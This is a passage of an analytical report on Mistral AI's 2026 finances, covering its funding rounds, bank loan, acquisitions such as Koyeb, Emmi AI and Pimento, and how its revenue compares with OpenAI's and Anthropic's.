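Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said on 8 September that annual recurring revenue was on course to reach $1 billion by December. He gave no current figure. His statement confirms that Mistral's target was still a yearly pace of sales rather than a full-year total. If sales grow steadily to that pace, recognised revenue for 2026 would be about €550 million.

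The table gives estimates of the cash Mistral needed, with an assumed €200 million of costs outside both budgets, such as sales staff, engineers on customer projects, and power for the machines that serve customers. The last column shows the more generous case, in which revenue for the year reaches €1 billion.

| Research spending that is also equipment | Total spending | Cash needed if revenue is €550 million | Cash needed if revenue is €1 billion |
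|---|---|---|---|
| €800 million | €1.4 billion | €850 million | €400 million |
| €500 million | €1.7 billion | €1.15 billion | €700 million |
| None | €2.2 billion | €1.65 billion | €1.2 billion |

The lower half of the range seems more likely because Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres. But the estimate leaves out acquisitions, and early payments for the sites due in 2027 could raise equipment spending above €1 billion.

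Mistral does not appear to have published a profit or loss. In March, The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* said the company was unlikely to be profitable anytime soon. That is very likely correct, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. At Mensch's 50% gross margin, €550 million of revenue leaves €275 million to pay for everything else. If the whole research budget counts as a 2026 expense, Mistral loses €725 million before sales and administration. If €800 million of that budget is for new chips, accountants would charge only about €80 million of that amount this year, and research would cost €280 million, almost the same as the €275 million available. The costs of older machines, rented computing and the sales force would still produce a loss, but a much smaller one.

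### September 2025: €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML

Mistral's first funding rounds were modest by industry standards. Ostrovsky lists €105 million in June 2023, led by the American firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, and €385 million that December, led by another American firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

The September 2025 round was much bigger. ASML led it, investing €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion total. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion post-money, which means the valuation includes the new cash. ASML (2025) put its stake at about 11% "on a fully diluted basis", which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The investment made ASML Mistral's largest shareholder.

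ASML also got a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which went to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. ASML says the role is to advise on strategy and technology decisions, so the seat gives it influence but apparently no veto.

The remaining €400 million came from DST Global and from existing investors, including Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. According to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), the money was for scientific research on the problems of "strategic industries". That description doesn't mention data centres, but Mistral was already installing its own servers by then. Money from a share sale can pay for servers as well as research.

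### March 2026: $830 million from seven banks

Six months later Mistral borrowed for the first time, as The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) reported. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. The money went towards the 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

The loan consists of about $720 million and €94 million, according to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral. Borrowing mainly in dollars makes sense for buying American chips, but Mistral earns most of its revenue in Europe, so a stronger dollar would make the debt harder to repay. Both sides' law firms list specialists in hedging or derivatives on the deal, which suggests that Mistral protected itself against at least some of this currency risk.

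The loan is "limited recourse", which means that if Mistral fails to repay, the banks can claim the chips and the income from them but have only limited rights to the rest of the company. Linklaters, which acted for the banks, called it the first loan of this type for GPU infrastructure in Europe.

Borrowers usually put the assets behind such a loan in a separate company. Mistral has at least one suitable company. BODACC's *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), a notice in France's official bulletin of company records, registers "Mistral Compute 9", which has €1 of capital and was set up to buy, lease and run computing equipment for AI. Mensch was its first president, and a company called Mistral Compute Holding later replaced him, according to BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026). Neither notice mentions the loan, so the connection is only a possibility.

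Borrowing lets Mistral's shareholders keep all of their company. If it had raised the €700 million by selling shares at the September 2025 price, they would have given up nearly 6% of it. But Mistral has to repay the banks on schedule, whether or not it finds customers for the chips.

### Why lenders want signed customers

Someone who buys shares in Mistral can accept a high risk of failure, because the shares could be worth several times as much if the company succeeds. A bank gets back only its loan and the interest, however well Mistral does, so it cares mainly about what happens if the company does badly. Mistral's chips are poor security for a loan, since their resale value drops as newer ones come out, and a borrower with empty data centres will probably be selling its chips when demand for them is low.

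The interest rate and length of the Paris loan do not appear to be public. If Mistral repays the $830 million in equal instalments over five years at 8% interest, it would pay $208 million a year. Running the chips, which use about 28 megawatts, would cost another $110 million a year at the $4 million per megawatt assumed earlier. The site would need $318 million a year in sales to cover both.

At the price Mensch gave the deputies, $20 million a year per megawatt, full capacity would bring in $552 million a year, and Mistral could cover its costs by selling 58% of it. At the lower price implied by his estimate of €10,000 per kilowatt, full capacity would bring in $331 million, and Mistral would have to sell 96%. Given that range, a bank would want customer contracts before lending, ideally ones that require customers to pay even if they leave the machines idle.

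The payments are harder to make when Mistral uses the chips for training. Research brings in no money from outside, so the company has to pay from its other income or its shareholders' cash.

Mensch also linked demand to debt in his evidence to the Assemblée nationale. He said Mistral already paid large sums for data centre space and wanted to pay more, but needed more demand first. He complained that Europe lacked this kind of long-term planning.

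Nvidia may have given the banks some of their certainty about the Paris loan. Gide writes that Mistral will make the capacity there available "notably" to Nvidia, without saying how much or at what price. If Nvidia pays for it, the banks can count on a very wealthy customer. But Nvidia also sold Mistral the chips and owns some of its shares, so its purchases would be weaker evidence of independent demand than a contract with an insurer or a carmaker.

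The July agreement with Microsoft looks like stronger support for future loans. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft is also a shareholder, but it has a large cloud business whose customers can use the capacity, and few lenders would doubt its ability to pay. The five-year commitments from ASML, CMA CGM and others in August serve the same purpose, probably on a smaller scale. Mistral does not appear to have announced a loan backed by any of these contracts.

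### September 2026: €3 billion, led by Samsung

News of the next share sale leaked before the sale became official. In July Mensch declined to comment on a Bloomberg report that Mistral was trying to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. Telecompaper's *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round* also mentions a summer rumour that Samsung was discussing an investment of around €1 billion.

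The announcement on 8 September confirmed the amount and a slightly higher valuation, more than €21 billion post-money. Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leaders were PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is backed by the EU and managed by the investment firm EQT. The other new investors were Advent, the state of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock. ASML, Nvidia, Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and more than a dozen other existing shareholders also took part, but Microsoft did not.

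Mistral AI called its sale of shares to investors the largest by a European technology company. It did not publish how much each investor put in. If the rumour about Samsung was right, Samsung paid €1 billion for a little under 5% of the company.

At the €21.3 billion valuation reported by Journal du Net, the new investors' €3 billion bought about 14% of Mistral. The rest of the company was worth €18.3 billion, 56% more than the whole company was worth a year earlier. ASML's original €1.3 billion investment would have grown to about €2 billion on paper if Mistral issued no other new shares in between.

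The money is mainly for research and for the computing power to train stronger models, although Mistral also lists infrastructure, sales and international growth. Mistral needed very little of it for 2026, because the 2025 round and the bank loan had together brought in about €2.4 billion. Even with the highest cash need in the table, Mistral could have spent €750 million of that before 2026 and still had enough for all of that year.

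At the 2026 rate of spending, €3 billion would last roughly two to three and a half years, but Mistral plans to spend faster. At Mensch's figure of $50 million per megawatt, €3 billion would cover the five-year cost of about 70 megawatts, provided none of it went to research. If lenders paid 70% of the cost of each project, the same money could support about €10 billion of construction, or some 230 megawatts, enough for the 200 megawatts Mistral wants by the end of 2027. A gigawatt would cost about €43 billion, so shareholders would still have to provide around €13 billion with the same share of borrowing.

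### Who owns Mistral, and whether it will list

At the end of the May hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain asked whether the Americans could buy Mistral. Mensch answered that venture capital firms owned less than 30% of it. He said Mistral would have been delighted to take investment from European ones, but that there weren't any.

Mensch acknowledged that the share of any gain on Mistral that goes to American venture funds' managers will leave Europe for the United States. But he said some of the share that goes to the funds' outside investors, who supply most of the money, will come back to Europe, because American funds raise money all over the world.

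His figure covers only part of the American stake, because it leaves out Nvidia, Microsoft and probably Salesforce's investment arm, which are companies rather than ordinary venture firms. It also predates the September round, in which American venture firms bought more shares and BlackRock came in. That round brought in Korean and European public money too, so the American share could have risen or fallen. In any case, several funds that together hold less than 30% don't control the company, especially if their interests differ.

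Mensch told the deputies that people ask to buy Mistral and that the company turns them down. He said that a founder whose company gets bought has "in a way" failed, and that it is damaging for Europe that so many of its entrepreneurs plan to sell to Americans. Refusing to sell also gives Mistral's investors fewer ways to cash out. Venture funds usually have to return money to their backers after about ten years, and Mistral's first venture investors put money in in 2023. Without a takeover, they can sell their shares to other private investors or wait for a stock market listing.

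Mistral's tone on a listing has shifted back and forth for almost two years. In January 2025 Mensch said a listing was the plan. By March he had denied plans for an IPO, Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*. In January 2026 he called a listing very far away, and in May he told the deputies that Mistral was heading for one "à terme" (eventually). In September Bergqvist called a listing "always of course an optionality" and said Mistral had no discussions under way.

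These statements are consistent if Mistral wants to list one day but doesn't need to yet. While it can raise €3 billion privately, it can avoid publishing quarterly figures, which would be uncomfortable while it is losing money. Its need for capital may still lead it to list. Mensch said in May that nobody in Europe's capital markets could supply the tens of billions that the largest data centres require, and he blamed the lack of pension funds in countries such as France. The Scaleup Europe Fund is a start, but if banks won't lend enough for the gigawatt of data-centre capacity, a listing is one of the few ways to raise that much without selling the company.

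### Is it a bubble?

In May, two deputies questioned Mensch about the industry's finances. Chatelain said some economists doubted whether the industry's business model was stable, given the cost of building and maintaining data centres and the low prices customers pay. Arnaud Saint-Martin said he believed there was a bubble, called the valuations "indécentes", and asked how Mistral was protecting itself against a collapse.

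Mensch replied to Chatelain that a bubble means people have overestimated demand, but the industry's problem was a lack of supply. He listed shortages of processors, memory, circuit boards, hard disks, electricity and the helium that chip factories use. He also argued that Americans would not invest a trillion dollars a year unless they expected to get two trillion back.

That last argument is weak, because investors in every bubble expect to make money. The shortage Mensch described is better evidence. In July, Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) also described high-end chips as increasingly scarce. But a shortage shows only that customers want more computing at today's prices, not that those prices will repay the cost of the machines over five years. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable.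 Internet traffic kept growing, but they laid so much cable that prices collapsed and many of them went bankrupt. Applying Mensch's definition would not have revealed that danger, and he conceded that the AI industry had not fully reached the revenue it needs.

Mensch's better defence is that customers get their money's worth. He told the deputies that some had gained €50 million from a single use of AI because their machines ran better, and that some customer service teams now needed only a fifth of the time for a task. If gains like these are common, customers can keep paying after the novelty wears off. But Mensch was repeating what satisfied clients had told Mistral, their supplier, and he admitted that there were few studies of the whole economy yet.

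If Mensch is wrong, Mistral still has the €3 billion it raised in September, which a fall in share prices would not take away. Its known bank debt is less than a quarter of that amount. But raising more money could be harder, because banks might want a higher interest rate and more signed customers before making another loan, and investors in the next share sale might not accept €21 billion as the starting point for valuing the company.

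Some of Mistral's funding also comes from companies that themselves depend on the AI boom. Nvidia sells it chips, owns shares in it and has access to its capacity. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Samsung, which makes memory, both earn more when AI companies buy more chips. In a slump, these companies' profits would fall at the same time as Mistral's sales, so they might have less to invest when Mistral most needed the money. Saint-Martin asked how Mistral would protect itself, but Mensch, who answered his other questions, did not answer that one.

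## The companies Mistral bought after Davos

Mistral bought five companies between February and early November 2026 and does not appear to have announced another by early December. The acquisitions brought it engineers and technology but very little revenue. Only Emmi AI, an Austrian company that speeds up engineering simulations, is likely to have cost a large sum, perhaps €330 million.

| Company | Announced | What it does | People joining | Price | Destination within Mistral |
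|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | February | runs applications without server management | 13 to 16 | not published | Mistral Compute |
| Emmi AI | May | predicts the results of physics simulations | more than 30 | €330 million (estimate) | Science and Applied AI units |
| Pimento | September | makes advertising with AI | not published | €12.7 million (reported) | Vibe |
| New Material | October | designs software around AI models | not published | not published | new Solutions Design team |
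| SkipLabs | November | builds programming languages and code checkers | 6 | not published | new Language team |

Mensch said at Davos that some deals were already in progress. Koyeb was presumably one of them, since Mistral announced the purchase the following month.

### Koyeb and the use of Mistral's machines

A company that rents an ordinary cloud server has to choose its size, install software on it and add more servers when traffic grows. Koyeb's platform does this work automatically. A developer uploads an application, and the platform finds a machine for it, starts more copies as requests arrive and shuts them down when the requests stop. The industry calls this "serverless" computing because the customer doesn't have to manage the servers.

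Three former employees of the French cloud provider Scaleway founded Koyeb. According to TechCrunch's *Mistral AI buys Koyeb in first acquisition to back its cloud ambitions*, Koyeb expected its platform to become a "core component" of Mistral Compute. Its team would also help Mistral make better use of its GPUs and install models on customers' own hardware, which matters because most of Mistral's customers run its models themselves.

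Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* counts 13 employees who came with the deal, including the three founders, while TechCrunch counts the founders separately, for a total of 16. Neither company disclosed the price, according to The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb*. The newsletter cafetech, in *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral*, called the deal modest but took it as a sign that Mistral wanted to build a real cloud business.

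Even a small team could noticeably increase revenue, because idle machines cost Mistral almost as much as busy ones. If Mistral had 34 megawatts available for customers, at the $20 million a year per megawatt that Mensch gave the deputies, each extra percentage point of capacity sold would bring in nearly $7 million a year.

Serverless computing also carries a risk for the supplier, because customers usually pay only while their applications are running. A customer who rents a whole machine for a month pays even when it is idle. With serverless customers, Mistral has to fill the idle time with other customers' work.

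### Emmi AI and engineering simulations

Engineers usually test a design on a computer before they build it. To simulate airflow around a car, a conventional program called a solver divides the surrounding space into millions of small cells and repeatedly solves the airflow equations for all of them, which can take hours. A physics AI model is trained on the results of earlier simulations and predicts the airflow around a new shape directly. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* says such a model can produce a result in seconds, though with less detail.

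If one simulation takes four hours, a team with one machine running day and night can test 42 shapes in a week. With a trained model that needs ten seconds per shape, the team could test about 60,000. It would then run the four-hour simulation on the best few, because an error too small to affect the ranking of designs could still matter for the safety of the finished car.

In a post about the technology, Mistral AI (2026) wrote that engineers still evaluate a handful of variants when they should be exploring thousands. It added that these models could also be used after a product enters service, when solvers are too slow to keep up with live data. In a second post, *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026), the company says it also wants AI agents to operate the engineering tools that customers already have. That would let Mistral sell to manufacturers that don't intend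 to replace their solvers.

Emmi was less than two years old. It had raised the largest seed round (a company's first major funding) of any Austrian start-up, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria’s Emmi AI* (2026). More than 30 researchers and engineers were to join Mistral, and their base in Linz would become a Mistral office, according to DORDA, a law firm that advised on the deal.

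Of the five companies, Emmi has the clearest connection to Mistral's existing customers, because its staff already knew how to do the kind of simulation work Mistral had taken on for ASML and BMW.

Mistral did not disclose the price. Startupbusiness' *European AI hub* reported rumours of hundreds of millions of euros, mostly in Mistral shares. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*, gave an estimate of €330 million without saying where it came from. The figures are compatible, but they could easily come from the same rumour.

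If the €330 million figure is right, Mistral paid up to €11 million for each person who joined. If it paid "mostly in shares", the cash part would be less than €165 million. At the September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, the new shares would be between 1.4% and 2.7% of the company. The cash would add to what Mistral needed from investors and lenders in 2026.

Sellers who were paid in shares may have ended up with more than the purchase price. If Mistral valued the shares at the September 2025 price, a seller who took €100 million of them in May held about €150 million on paper after the September 2026 funding round. Mistral's other shareholders would have given up that gain.

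### Pimento and the cost of paying in shares

Pimento started in 2022 as a tool for collecting visual ideas and later moved into advertising. Its AI, Pix, asks a marketing team questions to turn a vague idea into a usable brief, then helps produce the slogan, image or short animation. The company claimed on its website to have more than 180 brands as customers (Dina, 2026, *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*).

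Mistral apparently wanted the team's skills more than those customers, based on comments from a source close to the deal cited in *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d’une start-up spécialisée dans la pub* (Paquette and Rees, 2026), an article for the French news site L'Informé. Pimento's staff were to improve Vibe, especially the experience of using it. The article did not say what would happen to the advertising product.

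Three prices for Pimento circulated within days. Mistral told AFP it was paying "several million euros". L'Informé reported about €3.8 million, and the technology site Sifted reported €12.7 million in cash and shares, based on documents it had reviewed. Kitson gives the most detailed account, which he credits to a website called Konsulteer. He writes that Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and 244,786 new Mistral shares for the other 52%.

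These figures can be reconciled, since L'Informé's €3.8 million is close to the cash portion alone and Kitson's total matches Sifted's. "Several million" would fit either amount. The exact share count may come from an official filing, because French companies have to register new share issues, but Mistral has not confirmed it and no such filing appears to have been widely reported. The €12.7 million total is fairly well supported, while the split between cash and shares is plausible but less certain.

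If the split is right, the two groups of sellers received very different prices:

| | Cash part | Share part |
|---|---|---|
| Portion of Pimento sold | 48% | 52% |
| Payment | €3.6 million | €9.1 million in Mistral shares |
| Value this implies for all of Pimento | €7.5 million | €17.5 million |

Sellers who took shares got more than twice as much for each percentage point of Pimento as sellers who took cash. One explanation is that Mistral paid outside investors in cash and paid the founders more, in shares, to persuade them to join and stay. Some premium is also reasonable because the shares are hard to sell while Mistral is private. Neither company has explained the difference.

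Paying this way let Mistral keep €9.1 million in cash. The €3.6 million it did pay in cash is less than it would spend in an average day in 2026, given total spending of at least €1.4 billion that year.

Paying in shares uses none of Mistral's cash, but it reduces existing owners' percentage of the company. At September's valuation of about €21.3 billion, €9.1 million of new shares is 0.04% of the company, so an investor with exactly 10% would end up with about 9.996%. That investor also owns part of Pimento through Mistral, so the deal leaves them worse off only if Pimento is worth less to Mistral than it paid.

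The cost of the Pimento deal depends on the share price in the contract. At €9.1 million for 244,786 shares, the price was about €37 per share. If that price predates the September round, the shares could have been worth around €14 million after it, and the whole deal nearly €18 million. Even then, the deal would barely dilute Mistral's owners, whereas the Emmi deal could dilute them 30 to 60 times as much.

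### New Material and SkipLabs

New Material, a design studio, joined Mistral in October. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) uses the example of a legal department to explain why Mistral needs a design studio. A model can summarise a contract in seconds, but lawyers also need to know which clause supports an answer, who may open each document, and how to compare two versions and approve a change. If they have to copy text from one program to another, the tool may not save them much time.

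The studio's team became Mistral's Solutions Design group, which designs and builds such tools with customers. It claims six years of experience in industries including cars, retail, law and healthcare. The group is supposed to report common problems to Mistral's product teams. For example, if several customers need to trace an answer back to its source, Mistral can build that feature once and sell it to all of them.

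Mistral announced its purchase of SkipLabs in November. The company's six engineers specialise in software that checks code, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages*. Such software includes compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the computer and reject some kinds of mistake, such as an attempt to add a name to a price. It also includes static analysers, which look for further errors without running the program. SkipLabs's founder, Julien Verlaguet, was previously an engineer at Meta.

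Human programmers can puzzle out a vague error message, but a coding agent needs one precise enough to act on by itself. It also needs fast checks, because it may run one after every change. If an agent makes 200 changes to a large program and each full check takes 30 seconds, it will wait 100 minutes in total. SkipLabs has experience with incremental computation, which recalculates only what a change affects. If that cut each check to one second, the total wait would fall to just over three minutes.

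LeMagIT's *IA agentique et programmation réactive* (2026) reports that the new team aims to build tools that test and validate generated code before developers see it. The obvious place for these tools would be Vibe's coding agent, though Mistral has not said which product will use them or when. Faster checking would suit Large 4, since its best results are in programming.

### Did Mistral buy any revenue?

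Pimento is the only one of the five with a published sales figure. Paquette and Rees report operating income of €730,000 for the previous year and a net loss of nearly €650,000. At August's exchange rate, that income is about $830,000, or less than 0.1% of a $1 billion run rate.

Pimento would add still less to Mistral's recognised revenue in 2026, because a buyer counts an acquired company's sales only from the date it takes control. Even if Mistral took over on 23 September and Pimento kept every customer, the remaining 100 days of the year would add about €200,000. The amount may be lower if the team stops working on advertising.

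Mistral presumably gained some paying customers from Koyeb, which said its platform would keep operating, and may have gained client projects from New Material. The acquisitions are unlikely to add much revenue, though. If each of the five companies had sales of €5 million a year, nearly seven times Pimento's, together they would supply less than 3% of the target. Emmi is the most likely exception because of its price, but it had existed for only about a year and a half and does not appear to have published any revenue.

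The purchases could help sales indirectly. A manufacturer might sign a contract because Mistral now has physics specialists, and a bank might buy more licences because New Material's designers made the software easier to use. But large customers take months to negotiate, so Koyeb and Emmi were much more likely to affect 2026 sales than the three companies that joined after mid-September. Mistral has not publicly linked any contract to an acquisition.

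There is also no sign that Mensch was counting on acquired sales when he made the forecast. Mistral mostly bought small technical teams rather than companies with many paying customers, and it reportedly wanted Pimento more for its developers than for its customers.

### One plan or too many businesses

FrenchWeb sees the purchases as parts of a single offer: Mistral supplies the model, the means to run it and the help a company needs to build an application. The Next Web had found "a clear strategic logic" in the first two purchases, arguing that Mistral could plausibly lead Europe in both fields.

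Mistral could combine these parts for a customer such as a carmaker. New Material's designers would ask the carmaker's engineers what they need from a design tool. Emmi's models would estimate how a new body shape performs, and coding agents with SkipLabs' checks would write the software that connects the tool to the carmaker's files. Koyeb's technology could run all of it in a Mistral data centre or on the carmaker's own servers. Each part gives the customer another reason to pay Mistral, even if the underlying language model is free to download.

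Pimento fits this account less well. Kitson describes the purchase as Mistral's entry into online marketing, which would have little to do with factories or banks. But if the team mainly works on Vibe, as both Dina and L'Informé report, Mistral has hired people who know how to make AI tools pleasant to use, which is a reasonable purchase for a company of researchers.

It is less certain that Mistral can do all of this at once. In a single year it trained a new flagship model, opened data centres, agreed to supply Microsoft and began hosting other developers' models. *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (FW.MEDIA, 2026) describes the company as changing its line of business. With industrial simulation, Mistral also enters a market where, as Techzine points out, other companies already compete. Siemens and Dassault Systèmes have sold engineering software to manufacturers for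 decades and know their customers' working habits much better than Mistral does.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also investing in teams that help companies use AI, according to FrenchWeb. This weakens Mensch's claim that American suppliers can't easily copy Mistral's close partnerships with customers. Both companies can hire designers and engineers in Europe too, and they have better models to offer.

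The acquisitions added too few employees to be a worry in themselves. Koyeb, Emmi and SkipLabs brought in around 50 people, about 5% of Mistral's workforce in May. Pimento probably added no more than 20, since its costs were only about €1.4 million a year. Supporting the companies' existing products could be more distracting. Koyeb has a cloud platform with outside users, Pimento has its advertising tool, and SkipLabs has an open-source programming framework and an agent that generates server software. Mistral will have to keep maintaining these or disappoint the people who rely on them.

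The acquisitions seem more likely than not to follow a single plan, mainly because four of the five teams do work that Mistral's large customers already need. But the plan depends on reusing what those teams build. Mistral could earn licence fees from several manufacturers if Emmi's engineers can adapt one physics model for all of them. If each manufacturer needs its own model and specialists, Mistral will have bought an expensive consulting business, and 30 engineers won't be able to serve many customers.

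## Mistral's revenue compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

The five purchases did little to change Mistral's size relative to its American competitors. Anthropic's sales were about 35 times Mistral's in early 2026 and around 95 times by the third quarter, even if Mistral was growing fast enough to reach its December target. OpenAI's lead grew only slightly over the same period, from about 50 times Mistral's sales to around 56 times, if Mistral was on target.

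### Sales in early and late 2026

Mensch's figure of just over $400 million was based on January's sales. That month Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Anthropic grew so quickly that its comparison with Mistral depends heavily on the month chosen. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of December, or 22 times Mistral's, and about six weeks later it was 35 times Mistral's.

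Better figures exist for later in the year because Anthropic had to publish accounts before listing its shares. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) with the American securities regulator on 2 November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion from July to September, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

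OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. But *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion.

Mistral's revenue from July to September has to be estimated. It would be about $180 million if the company's run rate rose steadily from $400 million in January towards $1 billion in December, or about $120 million if sales kept growing at the slow pace of the previous winter.

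| Period and measure | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic ÷ Mistral | OpenAI ÷ Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, run rate | $20 million | $1 billion | – | 50 | – |
| Start of 2026, run rate | $400 million | $9 billion | $20 billion | 22 | 50 |
| February 2026, run rate | $400 million | $14 billion | $20 billion | 35 | 50 |
| Third quarter of 2026, revenue, Mistral on target | $180 million | $17 billion | $10 billion | 95 | 56 |
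| Third quarter of 2026, revenue, Mistral at winter pace | $120 million | $17 billion | $10 billion | about 140 | 83 |

The gap between Mistral's revenue and Anthropic's widened, whichever estimate is right. To keep Anthropic's revenue at 35 times its own, Mistral would have needed $486 million in the third quarter. That is an annual run rate of more than $1.9 billion, nearly twice Mistral's target for December.

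The first two rows of the table are more favorable to Mistral. InterCapital gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2024 as $1 billion, 50 times the figure Mensch gave for Mistral. Mistral then grew faster than Anthropic and more than halved the ratio in a year, so in January 2026 it was reasonable to think that Mistral was catching up. After that, Anthropic's sales grew more than sevenfold in under eight months.

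Another count gives a similar result. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. If Mistral was on target, its annualised revenue that month was about $660 million, or 0.7% of the two companies' total, down from 1.2% in early 2026.

### OpenAI's stall in the autumn

OpenAI's revenue run rate then stayed roughly flat for two months, ending November at about $50 billion, about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). In October, OpenAI had still expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网.

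OpenAI's sales have grown 2.5-fold this year, from $20 billion to $50 billion. Mistral needs the same growth to get from $400 million to $1 billion. If Mistral hits its target and OpenAI's sales stay flat through December, OpenAI will be 50 times as large as Mistral at the end of the year, the same ratio as at the start.

The stall also matters directly to Mistral's forecast, because neither individuals nor companies raised their spending on OpenAI's products as much as OpenAI had expected. If businesses in general were becoming more careful about AI spending, Mistral would have been affected in the months when it needed to add the most revenue. The Journal's sources mostly blamed OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, and Forlini cites data showing Google's latest model gaining market share. That looks more like customers switching suppliers than buying less.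 But Anthropic's fourth quarter had not finished, so no accounts yet showed whether its customers were still spending more.

### What can distort the comparison

Comparing one company's run rate with the other's recognised revenue would cause the biggest error. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 at $4.585 billion, which was about half its run rate at the end of that year. Mistral's reported 2025 revenue of $200 million was also about half its run rate, so Anthropic was 22 or 23 times as large on either measure. Dividing Anthropic's run rate by Mistral's revenue would give 45, while dividing Anthropic's revenue by Mistral's run rate would give 11.

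OpenAI and Anthropic may also calculate their run rates differently, and OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage.

A rough check against third-quarter revenue suggests that neither company inflated its run rate by much. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) appeared in mid-August, halfway through the quarter, and four times Anthropic's revenue for that quarter is $68 billion. In early September, OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion, and four times its estimated third-quarter revenue is $40 billion.

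#### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model on Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, which accountants call gross reporting. A company that reports net records $80 of revenue and no expense. Both have $80 left to pay their other costs, but the first reports 25% more revenue.

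The choice depends on who controls the service and is responsible to the customer for delivering it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic considers itself the principal in these sales, while OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed for the article, said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

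A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. That would reduce the third-quarter ratio from 95 to between 85 and 89, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI at the time of the article from $25 billion to about $20 billion. Mistral also sells through cloud companies and does not appear to have disclosed which method it uses. The effect is probably modest, though, because most of its customers run its models themselves.

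#### Consumers, advertising and rented machines

The kind of customer affects the comparison more, mainly for OpenAI. OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. If they paid an average of $15 a month, which is only a guess, they would bring in $18 billion a year, more than a third of OpenAI's run rate. Advertising adds $3 billion. That would leave about $29 billion from everything else, roughly 32 times Mistral's November run rate if Mistral was on target. Some of the paying users may have subscriptions through an employer, in which case OpenAI's business sales are larger than this estimate.

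Anthropic is more similar to Mistral than OpenAI is. InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, or around $14.5 billion in the third quarter. That is 80 times Mistral's total revenue on the optimistic estimate. OpenAI is also expanding into Mistral's market. It told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, when Mistral needed to grow by about 28%.

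Part of Mistral's future revenue will come from renting computers to Microsoft rather than selling AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly buy computing capacity, will have no equivalent revenue. A large jump in Mistral's sales in 2027 could therefore make its models appear to be catching up when the growth came only from renting out computers.

Currency affects the comparison least. If Mistral's target is €1 billion rather than $1 billion, its sales on a steady path to that target would be somewhat higher and the ratios up to a sixth lower. Even if the target is in euros, Anthropic reports net revenue, and its consumer sales are excluded, Anthropic's business revenue in the third quarter was more than 60 times Mistral's.

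### Growth, spending and losses

Nolan reports that Anthropic's growth "slowed" to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. The slower rate is still nearly 14% a month, while Mistral needs less than 9% a month to reach its target. A small company can usually grow faster in percentage terms because each new contract adds proportionally more revenue, so it is a bad sign for Mistral that a company many times its size was growing faster than Mistral's plan required.

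Anthropic also estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is nearly as much as the roughly $655 million Mistral would recognise in all of 2026 if it reaches its target. Mistral cannot ignore price cuts on that scale, because many of its business customers could also buy from Anthropic.

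#### Computing

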